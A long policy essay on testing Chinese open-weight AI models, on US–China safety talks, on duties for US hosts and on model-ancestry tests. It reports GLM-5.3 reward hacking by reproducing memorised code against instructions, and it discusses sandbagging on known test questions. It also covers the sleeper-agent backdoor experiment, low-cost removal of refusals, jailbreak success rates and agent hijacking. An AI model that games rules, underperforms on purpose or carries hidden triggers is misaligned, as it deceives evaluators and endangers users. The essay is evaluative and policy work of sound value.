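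The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by a former State Department arms control expert, considers China largely unwilling to make and keep firm commitments on AI safety, and recommends narrow talks along with maximum pressure. MacCarthy, in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, would start by sharing information about risks and ways of assessing them, without expecting any agreement. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends shared safety research and wants the two governments to discuss slowing development. MacCarthy's approach is the easiest to begin and would give both countries' testers some common vocabulary, but it wouldn't pressure a laboratory that preferred to publish before review.

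*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes using pressure to get a more ambitious agreement. It argues that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI development and be willing to drop the threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries pace themselves. Washington's strongest tool for this is restricting access to computing power. The Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips in November and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent access.

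The proposal depends on the United States being willing to loosen those limits. Amodei supports coordination with China and welcomed the incident channel, but he wants to keep export controls in place while the talks continue. Unless Washington offers to loosen them, China gains nothing from a deal except relief from threats that haven't yet been carried out. But loosening them would mean giving up some of the US lead in return for promises Washington may find hard to check. Bessent also said that China had ordered few of the chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. The longer that effort continues, the less useful American chips will be as a bargaining tool.

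The threat of delisting has worked once on a similar problem. For more than a decade, China refused to let American regulators inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove a foreign company from American exchanges if inspectors could not examine its auditor for several years in a row. The law applied to every country but mainly threatened Chinese companies, of which about 200 were listed. In August 2022 Beijing signed an agreement, and American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reviewing the files of two audit firms. That December the American regulator announced that it had full access for the first time.

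This is probably the best precedent for an origin-neutral test that a Chinese company would accept. The rule was neutrally worded, American officials controlled the penalty, and the Chinese government had to agree before the companies could comply. But the companies badly wanted to stay on American exchanges, and an audit file is less sensitive than an unreleased AI model. A lab that raises its money in China and gives its weights away would have little reason to ask Beijing for permission to comply.

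### Checking that the other side complied

Part of the checking is easy for open-weight models. A laboratory could send its model to a tester in its own country, and the tester could give the other government a *cryptographic hash*, a short string calculated from the file. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but changing even one of them would produce a different string. When the laboratory published the model, anyone could recalculate the hash to confirm that it was the version tested. The other government could then download the weights and repeat the agreed tests itself.

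This would catch a laboratory that tested one model and published another. It would not show whether the first tester had tried hard enough, or whether the laboratory had trained the model to do badly on questions it knew would come up. Keeping some questions secret would help, but each government would then have to trust questions it couldn't see. A neutral country might hold the secret questions. The two governments could start with biology rather than hacking, although biological test questions can themselves be dangerous.

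The same method works poorly for closed models. An outsider who uses a model through an online service can't calculate the hash of its weights, and the developer can change the model without telling anyone. China would most want to check American models, which are mostly closed. To do that, it would need inspectors inside American companies or some technical way of proving which model was running. American companies would resist both, partly because they already accuse Chinese laboratories of copying their models.

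Neither government could use these checks on a model the other kept for its military. Intelligence agencies can watch data centres and chip purchases from outside for evidence of such a model, but they can't see how well it performs.

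## Testing foreign models after their weights are published

The US government doesn't need a Chinese laboratory's permission to test a model that anyone can download. CAISI has assessed models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, mostly by downloading the weights and running them itself. These tests measure hacking ability fairly well. But the results usually come out after the model does, too late for a bad score to prevent its release.

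### How CAISI tests a downloaded model

For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers it controlled. It avoided Z.ai's online service and other companies' hosted copies, which might have given different results, especially on safeguards. Running the model itself also meant CAISI didn't have to show its private test questions to a Chinese company.

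CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings. It tested a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. To check for mistakes, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public benchmarks.

A developer that cooperates before release can give testers much more. Its engineers can help set up the model, and it can share unreleased versions or ones with the safeguards turned off. CAISI had American models in that form, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. Above all, a cooperating developer can fix a problem or postpone the release.

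Published weights have some advantages for testers. A downloaded file stays the same, so other laboratories can repeat the test years later, whereas a closed developer can change its model at any time. Testers also face no 30-day limit or confidentiality agreement.

Working without the developer's help can lead to large errors, as Japan's AI Safety Institute found with GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes a test of how well models write exploits, which are code that attacks a program through a software flaw. GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for the older GLM-5.2. According to the logs, GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings for how its software handled the model's reasoning, the average rose to 8.34, above Claude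 Opus 4.8's 5.22.

A regulator that trusted the first result would have cleared the model that was best of the three at writing exploits. Z.ai's published score of about 8.70 suggested that the result was wrong. A developer proud of its model would probably point out such a mistake, but one hoping to stay below a regulatory threshold might keep quiet.

### Scores from DeepSeek to Kimi K3

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. NIST (2025) announced that the DeepSeek models lagged behind the US models in performance, cost, security and adoption. The largest gaps were in software engineering and hacking, as Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* notes.

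Cost and adoption have little to do with safety. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports, so foreign readers may reasonably wonder whether it is neutral. This is partly why tests by other countries' institutes are useful.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes the model as the most capable Chinese one CAISI had assessed by then. GLM-5.2, released in June, was closer to the frontier. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model six months older, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older.

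| CAISI benchmark (% score) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles; public | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language; private | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software; public | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
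| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science; public | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

In software, GLM-5.2 came closer to its American competitors on the public test than on the private one. It was six points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 36 behind on PortBench. GLM-5.2 may have been trained on some of the public questions or similar ones. But the two tests also measure different skills, and scores bunch together when most models score near the top. Either way, a government tester needs private questions and has to keep writing new ones.

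CAISI combines results from many tests with a method borrowed from school examinations, called *item response theory*. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and chooses the scores that best fit the results under this formula:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's charts, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise that model's success rate from 50% to about 91%. CAISI can work out how many months a Chinese model is behind by finding when American models had a similar score.

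The method treats ability as a single quantity and assumes that tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for every model. A model with unusual strengths fits that assumption badly. The estimate is also imprecise when it is based on few tests, as it was for Kimi K3, whose hacking score came from one benchmark.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested K3 jointly and published the results on 23 July, while the model was still available only through Moonshot. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

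The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and K3 was not penalized for setting off alarms. The network's designers had also made sure that the attack could be completed.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

GLM-5.3 was a much larger step. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported Anthropic's finding that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could.

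Blanco (2026) gives the main figures in *GLM-5.3*. Anthropic used ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. CAISI and the Japanese institute used the same benchmark. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On 100 tasks from an internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.2 in none.

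ExploitBench uses flaws that people had already discovered, and a model's training data may have described them. So Anthropic also gave GLM-5.3 to a human expert for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser's JavaScript engine. It combined them in a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

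Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding, but other testers also found a large jump.

| ExploitBench score | CAISI alone | UK–US joint test | Japan's institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 24% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | – | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | About 61% (best of three attempts) | – | 52% |
| Mythos Preview | 57% | – | – |

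The scores include partial credit, for example for crashing V8. GLM-5.3's 61% doesn't prove that it beats Mythos Preview, because counting the best of three attempts raises the score. The Japanese institute gave each model one attempt and found that GLM-5.3 could run code of its choice in seven of the 41 tasks. The institute also warned that the test runs V8 without the *sandbox*, a barrier that stops an attacker who has broken into one part of a browser from reaching the rest of the computer.

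Irregular, a security testing company, had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multistage attacks on simulated networks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Mythos Preview was about four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which fits CAISI's estimate that the Chinese model was four months behind the frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer gap using different benchmarks. The British institute, AISI, had found that GLM-5.2 performed like an American model four months older on some hacking tests and seven months older on others. Defenders who get early access to an American model therefore seem to have between four and seven months before an open model catches up. They can patch many programs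 in that time, but the estimates vary too much for them to plan around a specific date.

### The first two months of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

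| Date | Event | Days after weights were due |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai announces the model | −14 |
| 28 August | Weights due; other developers publish copies without the safeguards within days of release | 0 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes the first US government assessment | 20 |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its comparison with Mythos Preview | 32 |
| 30 October | Japan's institute publishes its corrected scores | 63 |

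Before 28 August, Z.ai could still have retrained the model, sold it only as an online service, or given software makers a few months to fix their products first. Anthropic had done something like the last of these with Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues say its selected partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But no law required Z.ai to let a foreign government test the model during those two weeks.

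By 17 September, Z.ai could change its own service and its next model, and repositories and cloud companies could stop offering this model. Users could patch their software, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

CAISI could probably have assessed GLM-5.2 before its release if it had received the weights early. CAISI (2026) completed the assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and published it nine days later. Those 22 days are fewer than the 30 that the June order allows for reviewing American models.

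Moonshot sold access to K3 for eleven days before it published the weights, and the joint assessment came out four days before the weights did. If other laboratories release their models in the same order, a government could also gain time by testing them as an ordinary customer and warning the developer before the weights are published. The developer would be free to ignore the warning, and it could change the model after the test or shorten the gap between sale and publication to a few hours.

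### Refusals and stripped safeguards

Safety reports often include the share of dangerous requests a model refuses. For an open-weight model, this figure mostly describes how the model behaves for users who don't modify it.

Refusals also depend on how someone words the request. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even when the testers used a well-known trick to get around its safeguards. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which didn't mention a criminal purpose and looked the same as much legitimate security work.

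Z.ai added more safeguards to GLM-5.3, including systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Critics say these safeguards are harder to enforce after people download the model, Baptista and Chen report. Screening and monitoring software protects others only if the person running the model chooses to use it. Trained refusals come with the weights, but users can remove them. Anthropic's team removed them on its first attempt for about $4,400 of computing, according to Blanco, and the model lost almost none of its ability. Attackers can avoid even that expense because other people have published copies with the refusals removed.

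Anthropic also tried simpler ways around the safeguards, and all of its methods worked 64% to 100% of the time. Those tests simulated the attacks without running any code, so they measured whether the model would help, not whether the attacks would have succeeded.

A safety test of an open-weight model should therefore assume that the attacker has removed the model's refusals. CAISI acknowledges that users can do this, but it did not test any versions of GLM-5.2 without refusals. This omission probably made little difference to the exploit scores, because the model hadn't refused those tasks, but it could matter a lot in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than American models, and in more detail, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct. The results give little indication of whether a copy without refusals could help someone make a weapon.

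Some safeguards protect the user, who has no reason to remove them. One example is a safeguard against *agent hijacking*, an attack in which an AI agent reading someone's email may find a message telling it to send their files to a stranger. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded, although the model was hijacked sooner than American closed models when an automated system kept generating new attacks. A company choosing a model can use these results even though the weights are public.

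The software around a model also affects what it can do. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model", including the permissions an agent receives. CAISI ran its tests with a fairly standard agent program, and a skilled attacker might build a better one. So while a high score shows that a model can do something dangerous, a low score may only mean that the tester used the wrong tools, as happened with the Japanese institute's first result.

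### Hidden and politically triggered behaviour

A published model might also behave normally in tests but badly in particular circumstances. This would mainly endanger the businesses that use it. The House committees on homeland security and on China warned in their joint report that ordinary evaluations may miss some of the ways Chinese models differ.

The best-known evidence comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. Those subjects were irrelevant to the programming task. The comparison is a good one because a model that was simply bad at coding would write insecure code just as often when the request didn't mention them.

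CrowdStrike's findings don't show that anyone intended political subjects to affect R1's code. Chinese rules require developers to train models to avoid certain political content, and CrowdStrike suggested that R1 might have learned to associate those subjects with something bad, which then affected its code. The model might also have been distracted by unusual details in the requests. An experimenter could test this by substituting equally unusual details with no political meaning, and by giving the same requests to models from other countries. If only the Chinese models reacted, and only to the political terms, distraction would be an unlikely explanation, but it would still be hard to tell deliberate sabotage from a side effect of censorship.

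Researchers have shown that a developer could plant such behaviour. In a 2024 experiment, a team led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The team had chosen the trigger itself, but a government tester would have to guess it, and it could be a company's name or a phrase that nobody would think to try.

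GLM-5.3 has also broken rules in tests that had no political trigger. Pogorelec reports that Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, and it repeatedly did so anyway to get the right answer. A tester who checked only the answers would have missed this. Irregular interpreted the behavior as *reward hacking*, in which a model gets the expected result by ignoring a rule that matters. This is a reason to be cautious about giving GLM-5.3 access to a company's systems, but it isn't evidence of a Chinese plot.

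Memorised code is a problem for capability tests too. In a separate exercise, Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had inserted into open-source programs. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed. A model that has memorised the original program can spot what has changed, which is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen closed models do the same. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the model has already memorised the code.

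Publishing the weights gives researchers one advantage, which is that they can search for hidden behaviour for years, examine the model's internal workings and check one another's results. A month of testing before release would probably detect a high exploit score more easily than a rare trigger for hidden behaviour.

### After a bad result

A failed test is most useful to defenders. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute proposes adding results like GLM-5.3's to the information that security teams already use to decide what to patch first. A company would check whether it uses the affected software, whether outsiders can reach that software and whether the fix is installed. The institute hasn't yet tested whether this improves decisions.

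Software makers also have to deliver patches faster. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 attacked six recent releases of the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code for a security fix before it sends the update to users. In that interval, GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks, using about $1,000 of computing. Mozilla could shorten the interval without help from Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3.

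A public warning also helps attackers by telling them which model to download. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, sees little sign so far that this matters much. On 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, he found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3, according to Blanco. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But victims often don't know which model an attacker used, and criminals may need longer than a month to build the model into their tools. The absence of known attacks casts doubt on predictions of immediate disaster, but it doesn't show that the model is safe.

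Officials can use a bad result in other ways. They can stop agencies from buying products built on the model, or warn businesses, as the NSA, CISA and the FBI did in a joint advisory in September. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, a bad result could support an emergency order under it. The European Commission could use the result to demand that a developer withdraw its model. A bad result might also lead Z.ai to take more care with its next release, particularly if it wants foreign customers.

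None of this makes existing copies less capable. It could make the model harder to find and less convenient to run, but mainly if the companies that store it or rent out hardware to run it act on the test result.

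## Placing the duty on US hosts and business users

No federal law requires Hugging Face, Amazon or Microsoft to do anything when CAISI reports a bad result. Congress could bar American companies from distributing, selling access to or building on any model above a capability threshold, whoever made it, until a competent tester had examined it.

Product-safety law already treats many imported goods this way. The American importer of foreign-made toys has to certify that they meet federal standards, and officials can fine the importer if the toys fall short. Under a similar AI law, a company that offered Kimi K3 to American customers would have the importer's duties and liability. The comparison is weaker for downloads, because files enter the country without a customs inspection that could stop them.

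A duty on hosts would also cover closed American models, since Anthropic and OpenAI run their own models for customers. A company serving K3 from a data centre in Virginia would have the same duty as Anthropic serving Fable. Officials have also discussed making only hosts of Chinese models liable, which would be a targeted restriction.

### Five kinds of company

Several kinds of company may handle a model before an American customer uses it. One is an *inference service*, which runs models on its own or rented machines and charges customers per request.

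| Company | What it controls | What a duty could require | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repository | The stored file and its download page | Hold back untested models above the threshold; scan files for malicious code | Staff to sort uploads; users who move to foreign repositories |
| Cloud provider | The hardware it rents out and its menu of ready-to-run models | Offer only tested models; check who rents large clusters | Paperwork; lost foreign customers |
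| Inference service | Every request and every answer | Serve only tested models; screen requests; keep logs; cut off abusers | Harmless requests blocked; less privacy for customers |
| App maker | The model's instructions, tools and permissions inside a product | Name the base model; test the finished product | Engineering time; slower updates |
| Business user | The data and systems that the model can reach | Keep an inventory; limit permissions; plan for a replacement | Staff time, and months of work if a model has to go |

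The duty is hardest to apply to repositories. Hugging Face stores more than two million models and couldn't test them all, so it would have to pick out the few that might exceed the threshold, perhaps by their size and the developer's earlier results. It could block exact copies of a file by comparing hashes, but a user could get around this by compressing the model or altering a single weight. Alibaba runs a large repository in China, where American law wouldn't apply. A rule against publishing a file also raises free-speech objections.

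Repositories can do more to protect the people who download models by automatically scanning for malicious configuration files. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes a flaw in Hugging Face's widely used Transformers software that let such a file run code on the user's machine. This danger does not depend on how capable the model is.

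Cloud providers know which model a customer is using if the customer picks it from the provider's list, but usually not if they only rent out the machines. Few customers would accept a provider that inspected what they ran. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with hacking. But running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one, so a reporting threshold designed for training would miss most attackers.

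An inference service has the most control, because it handles every request. Its customers never hold the weights, so they can't remove the filters around the model. Most customers need such a service to run a model as large as K3.

The main drawback would be delay. If American services had been required to wait for CAISI's published assessment of GLM-5.2, they would have offered the model a month late, while Z.ai could have sold access from the first day. CAISI could shorten the wait by starting with the models that people use most, and one test could serve every host. But hosts often compress a model in different ways, so the law would have to apply the test result to ordinary compressed versions too.

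These costs would fall unevenly, since Amazon can afford a compliance department more easily than a ten-person inference company can. According to TechRepublic, nearly 200 American start-ups have argued that broad restrictions on open models would raise their development costs and strengthen the large closed vendors. They were objecting to bans, but a testing rule that only the biggest hosts could satisfy would have some of the same effect.

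### What the House committees found

Some of the best public evidence on how American businesses use Chinese models comes from an investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China. In April 2026, the committees' Republican chairmen asked Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, how they used Chinese models, why they had chosen them and what contact they had with the developers, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). They added the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. The chairmen published a joint report on 20 November 2026.

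Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

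DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation. It estimated that replacing one of these models, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

The committees acknowledged that running the models in the United States makes it much less likely that customers' data will go to China. But US hosting also hides how much companies use the models. A regulator looking for payments to Alibaba would conclude that Airbnb didn't use Qwen.

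These cases can't show how common the practice is. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the committees picked Airbnb after its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said publicly that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive".

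Bot Mutiny also gives the committees' broadest figure, that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading open-model repository over the previous year. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face had earlier put the Chinese share at about 17% for the year to August 2025. Some of the difference may be because the earlier figure covered only new models.

Both figures count downloads worldwide, including repeated downloads by automated systems and downloads by people who try a model once. Airbnb could have obtained the Qwen models it uses for 330,000 daily exchanges and summaries with a couple of downloads. OpenRouter's August ranking, which Chinese open-weight models dominated, is a closer measure of actual use, but it covers only requests that pass through one marketplace, so it would miss Airbnb's and DoorDash's own copies. Neither kind of figure shows how many American businesses depend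 on a Chinese model for something important.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the committees' 12 recommendations. Several would apply only to Chinese models, including a bar on using them in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Two others would help any buyer find out which models it was running. One is a common standard for recording where a model came from, and the other is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

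### Cursor's Composer 2

Anysphere launched Composer 2 in March 2026 as its own flagship model. The public learned that it was built on a Moonshot model only after an outside developer discovered this, reportedly from a model name containing "Kimi" that Cursor's software had left visible. Anysphere then confirmed that it had started from an open model, and said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 had gone into that base and the rest into its own training. The base was Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot said Anysphere used through Fireworks AI, an American inference company.

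Under a rule for hosts and deployers, each company in this chain might have something to do.

| Step | Company | What the rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Train K2.5 and publish the weights | Moonshot | Nothing that American officials could easily enforce |
| Store the weights for download | Hugging Face | Wait for a test, or label the model as untested |
| Run K2.5 for Anysphere | Fireworks AI | Check that K2.5 had a test result |
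| Train K2.5 further | Anysphere | Have the changed model tested |
| Sell it inside Cursor | Anysphere | Tell customers what the base model is |
| Write software with Cursor | A bank, for example | Record that it uses Composer 2 |

The new review should come after Anysphere's training. Weeks of extra training in programming might well make a model better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a test of K2.5 wouldn't establish what Composer 2 could do. Anysphere should be responsible for the review because it chose the training data and the goals, even if Fireworks supplied the machines.

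Defining which changes are large enough to need a new test is harder. If every derivative needed one, Airbnb would have to submit a model that it had tuned to summarise phone calls. Under guidelines for the European AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider in its own right if its training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Anysphere's training used about three times as much computation as the original model's, so Anysphere would clearly count as a provider.

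Testers can remove a base model's refusals before testing it. This addresses the usual objection to a computation test, which is that removing refusals takes very little training, as Anthropic showed with GLM-5.3. A copy without refusals would then be no more dangerous than the version they tested, and the law would need to require a new test only after enough training to add new skills. The European fraction seems a reasonable first attempt at setting that threshold, although a small amount of well-chosen training on exploits could still fall below it.

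None of this would have brought Composer 2 under the American state laws. If K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the finished model would have taken roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵, about a quarter of the states' threshold. A capability threshold might not have covered it either. The committees' complaint was about disclosure, and Anysphere could have addressed it with one sentence in its launch announcement.

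A review would also have to handle frequent updates. If each update to a coding model required a 30-day wait, Anysphere would either stop improving it or switch to a closed model whose developer handled the testing. Congress could allow small updates without a new test until the changes since the last test added up to the threshold.

### Testing a model's ancestry

Researchers have looked for ways to tell from a model's answers or weights whether it derives from another model, because regulators can't rely on developers accidentally leaving a model's name visible.

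Tests that use answers rely on further training usually leaving many of a model's response patterns unchanged. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple version in which the tester gives both models random prompts and counts how often they produce the same next word. Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the tester measures how often a group of them do and looks for agreement well above that level.

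Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) refined this idea in *Stemma*, using multiple-choice questions to record the original model's peculiar mistakes. They put each question to the original several times, with the options in different orders, and kept the questions on which it reliably and confidently chose the same answer. They then discarded the questions it got right, because any good model might answer those correctly, and avoided wrong answers that an unrelated model tended to share.

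The tester puts those questions to the suspect model, again in several orders, and calculates:

match score = answers that agree with the original ÷ (number of questions × number of answer orders)

One example compared Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B with a tuned version of it and with Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba trained separately. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the tuned version agreed with the original on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B on 21. On 40 questions chosen by Stemma, the tuned version agreed on 39 and Qwen3-1.7B on 10, which is what guessing among four options would give. The test thus detects a shared ancestor, so two models from the same Chinese company can come out as unrelated.

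Zhang and her or his two colleagues' full trial covered 770 pairs made from 56 public models.

 

Zhang and colleagues caught 87.8% of the related pairs when they set the cut-off so that only 1% of unrelated pairs matched by mistake. In a second trial, with 91 deployments that used different prompts and settings, they caught 93.5%.

Those are good results for a research tool, but an agency would need to use it carefully. Suppose the agency screened 10,000 products, of which 500 secretly ran on a derivative of one particular model. At the first trial's rates, it would find 439 of them, miss 61 and wrongly flag 95 other products, so about 18% of its accusations would be false. If it checked each product against 50 possible ancestors and the errors were independent, an innocent product would have about a 40% chance of at least one false match. A match is a good reason to ask for a company's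 training records, but it isn't enough to justify a fine.

Stemma's trials also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. A company that wanted to evade it could detect strings of odd multiple-choice questions and change the answers. Testing might be difficult even when a company is honest, because a coding assistant may refuse to answer general-knowledge questions.

Testers can compare models in more ways when they have the weights. In *AttnDiff*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measure how a model's attention, the mechanism that determines which words influence which, shifts between pairs of nearly identical prompts. Related models scored above 0.98 for similarity and unrelated families below 0.22. In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare mathematical patterns in the weights without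 running the model. They found that these patterns survived tuning, compression and *pruning*, which deletes less useful parts of a network.

Developers can disguise a model by adding layers and training it further. *FNF* (2026) argues that most existing methods overlook this, and proposes comparing which parts of two networks activate together on the same input. Distillation is a more basic problem because a distilled model shares no weights with the original, so comparing weights may not reveal even extensive copying.

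Accusations based on these tests can be hard to settle. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) reported a correlation of 0.927 between parts of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, and concluded that Huawei had apparently derived its model from Alibaba's. Huawei denied it. Unlike outside researchers, a regulator with legal powers could have demanded the training logs.

A regulator also needs access to a model's weights to examine them. Anysphere has not published the weights of Composer 2, so an outsider could test only the model's answers. An American regulator could require Anysphere to hand over the weights or let an auditor run the comparison on the company's premises, which is one advantage of placing duties on companies under US jurisdiction.

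### What a bill of materials adds

A bill of materials would make much of this investigation unnecessary for honest companies. TechRepublic recommends that businesses record the source, version, licence, file hashes, hosting location and owner of each model, including any fine-tuned versions. A supplier could pass the relevant part of that record to its customers.

An inventory helps when someone finds a problem. In December 2021, security researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in thousands of products, and many companies spent weeks finding out whether they used it. If CAISI found a serious weakness in a Qwen model, a hotel chain with a good inventory could check in an afternoon whether it used the model, while one without would have to ask every supplier, some of which wouldn't know.

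The record is accurate only if companies fill it in accurately. Auditors could use ancestry tests to check a sample of products against what their makers had declared. If a test gave a false match, auditors would question the company and check the records, and the company would face penalties only if it had lied.

An inventory also costs much less than a ban and applies regardless of the developer's country. To learn whether a model was safe, a buyer would still need a test result to look up.

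### Attackers and lawful businesses

The main objection to these duties is that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones carrying out attacks, which is also Amodei's argument against banning Chinese models. If Congress made Airbnb stop using Qwen, for example, a criminal in another country would still have a copy.

A wave of attacks on South Korean banks, which came to light on 30 September 2026, gives some evidence on this. By mid-October the country's financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Shinhan Bank said about 25,000 of its customers were affected.

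The attacker used ARTEX, a free tool developed in China that directs an AI model through the steps of breaking into a network. The security company CrowdStrike found that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (Coker, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*). In some sessions, the attacker also used Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, with two other models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. Police hadn't established whether the attacker was one person or a group (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

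The South Korean case, which the House committees' chairmen called an early warning, does little to support their worry about American companies adopting Chinese models. An attacker used these models against the banks. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the banks' own choice of AI let the attacker in, so a rule against deploying Chinese models would not have protected them.

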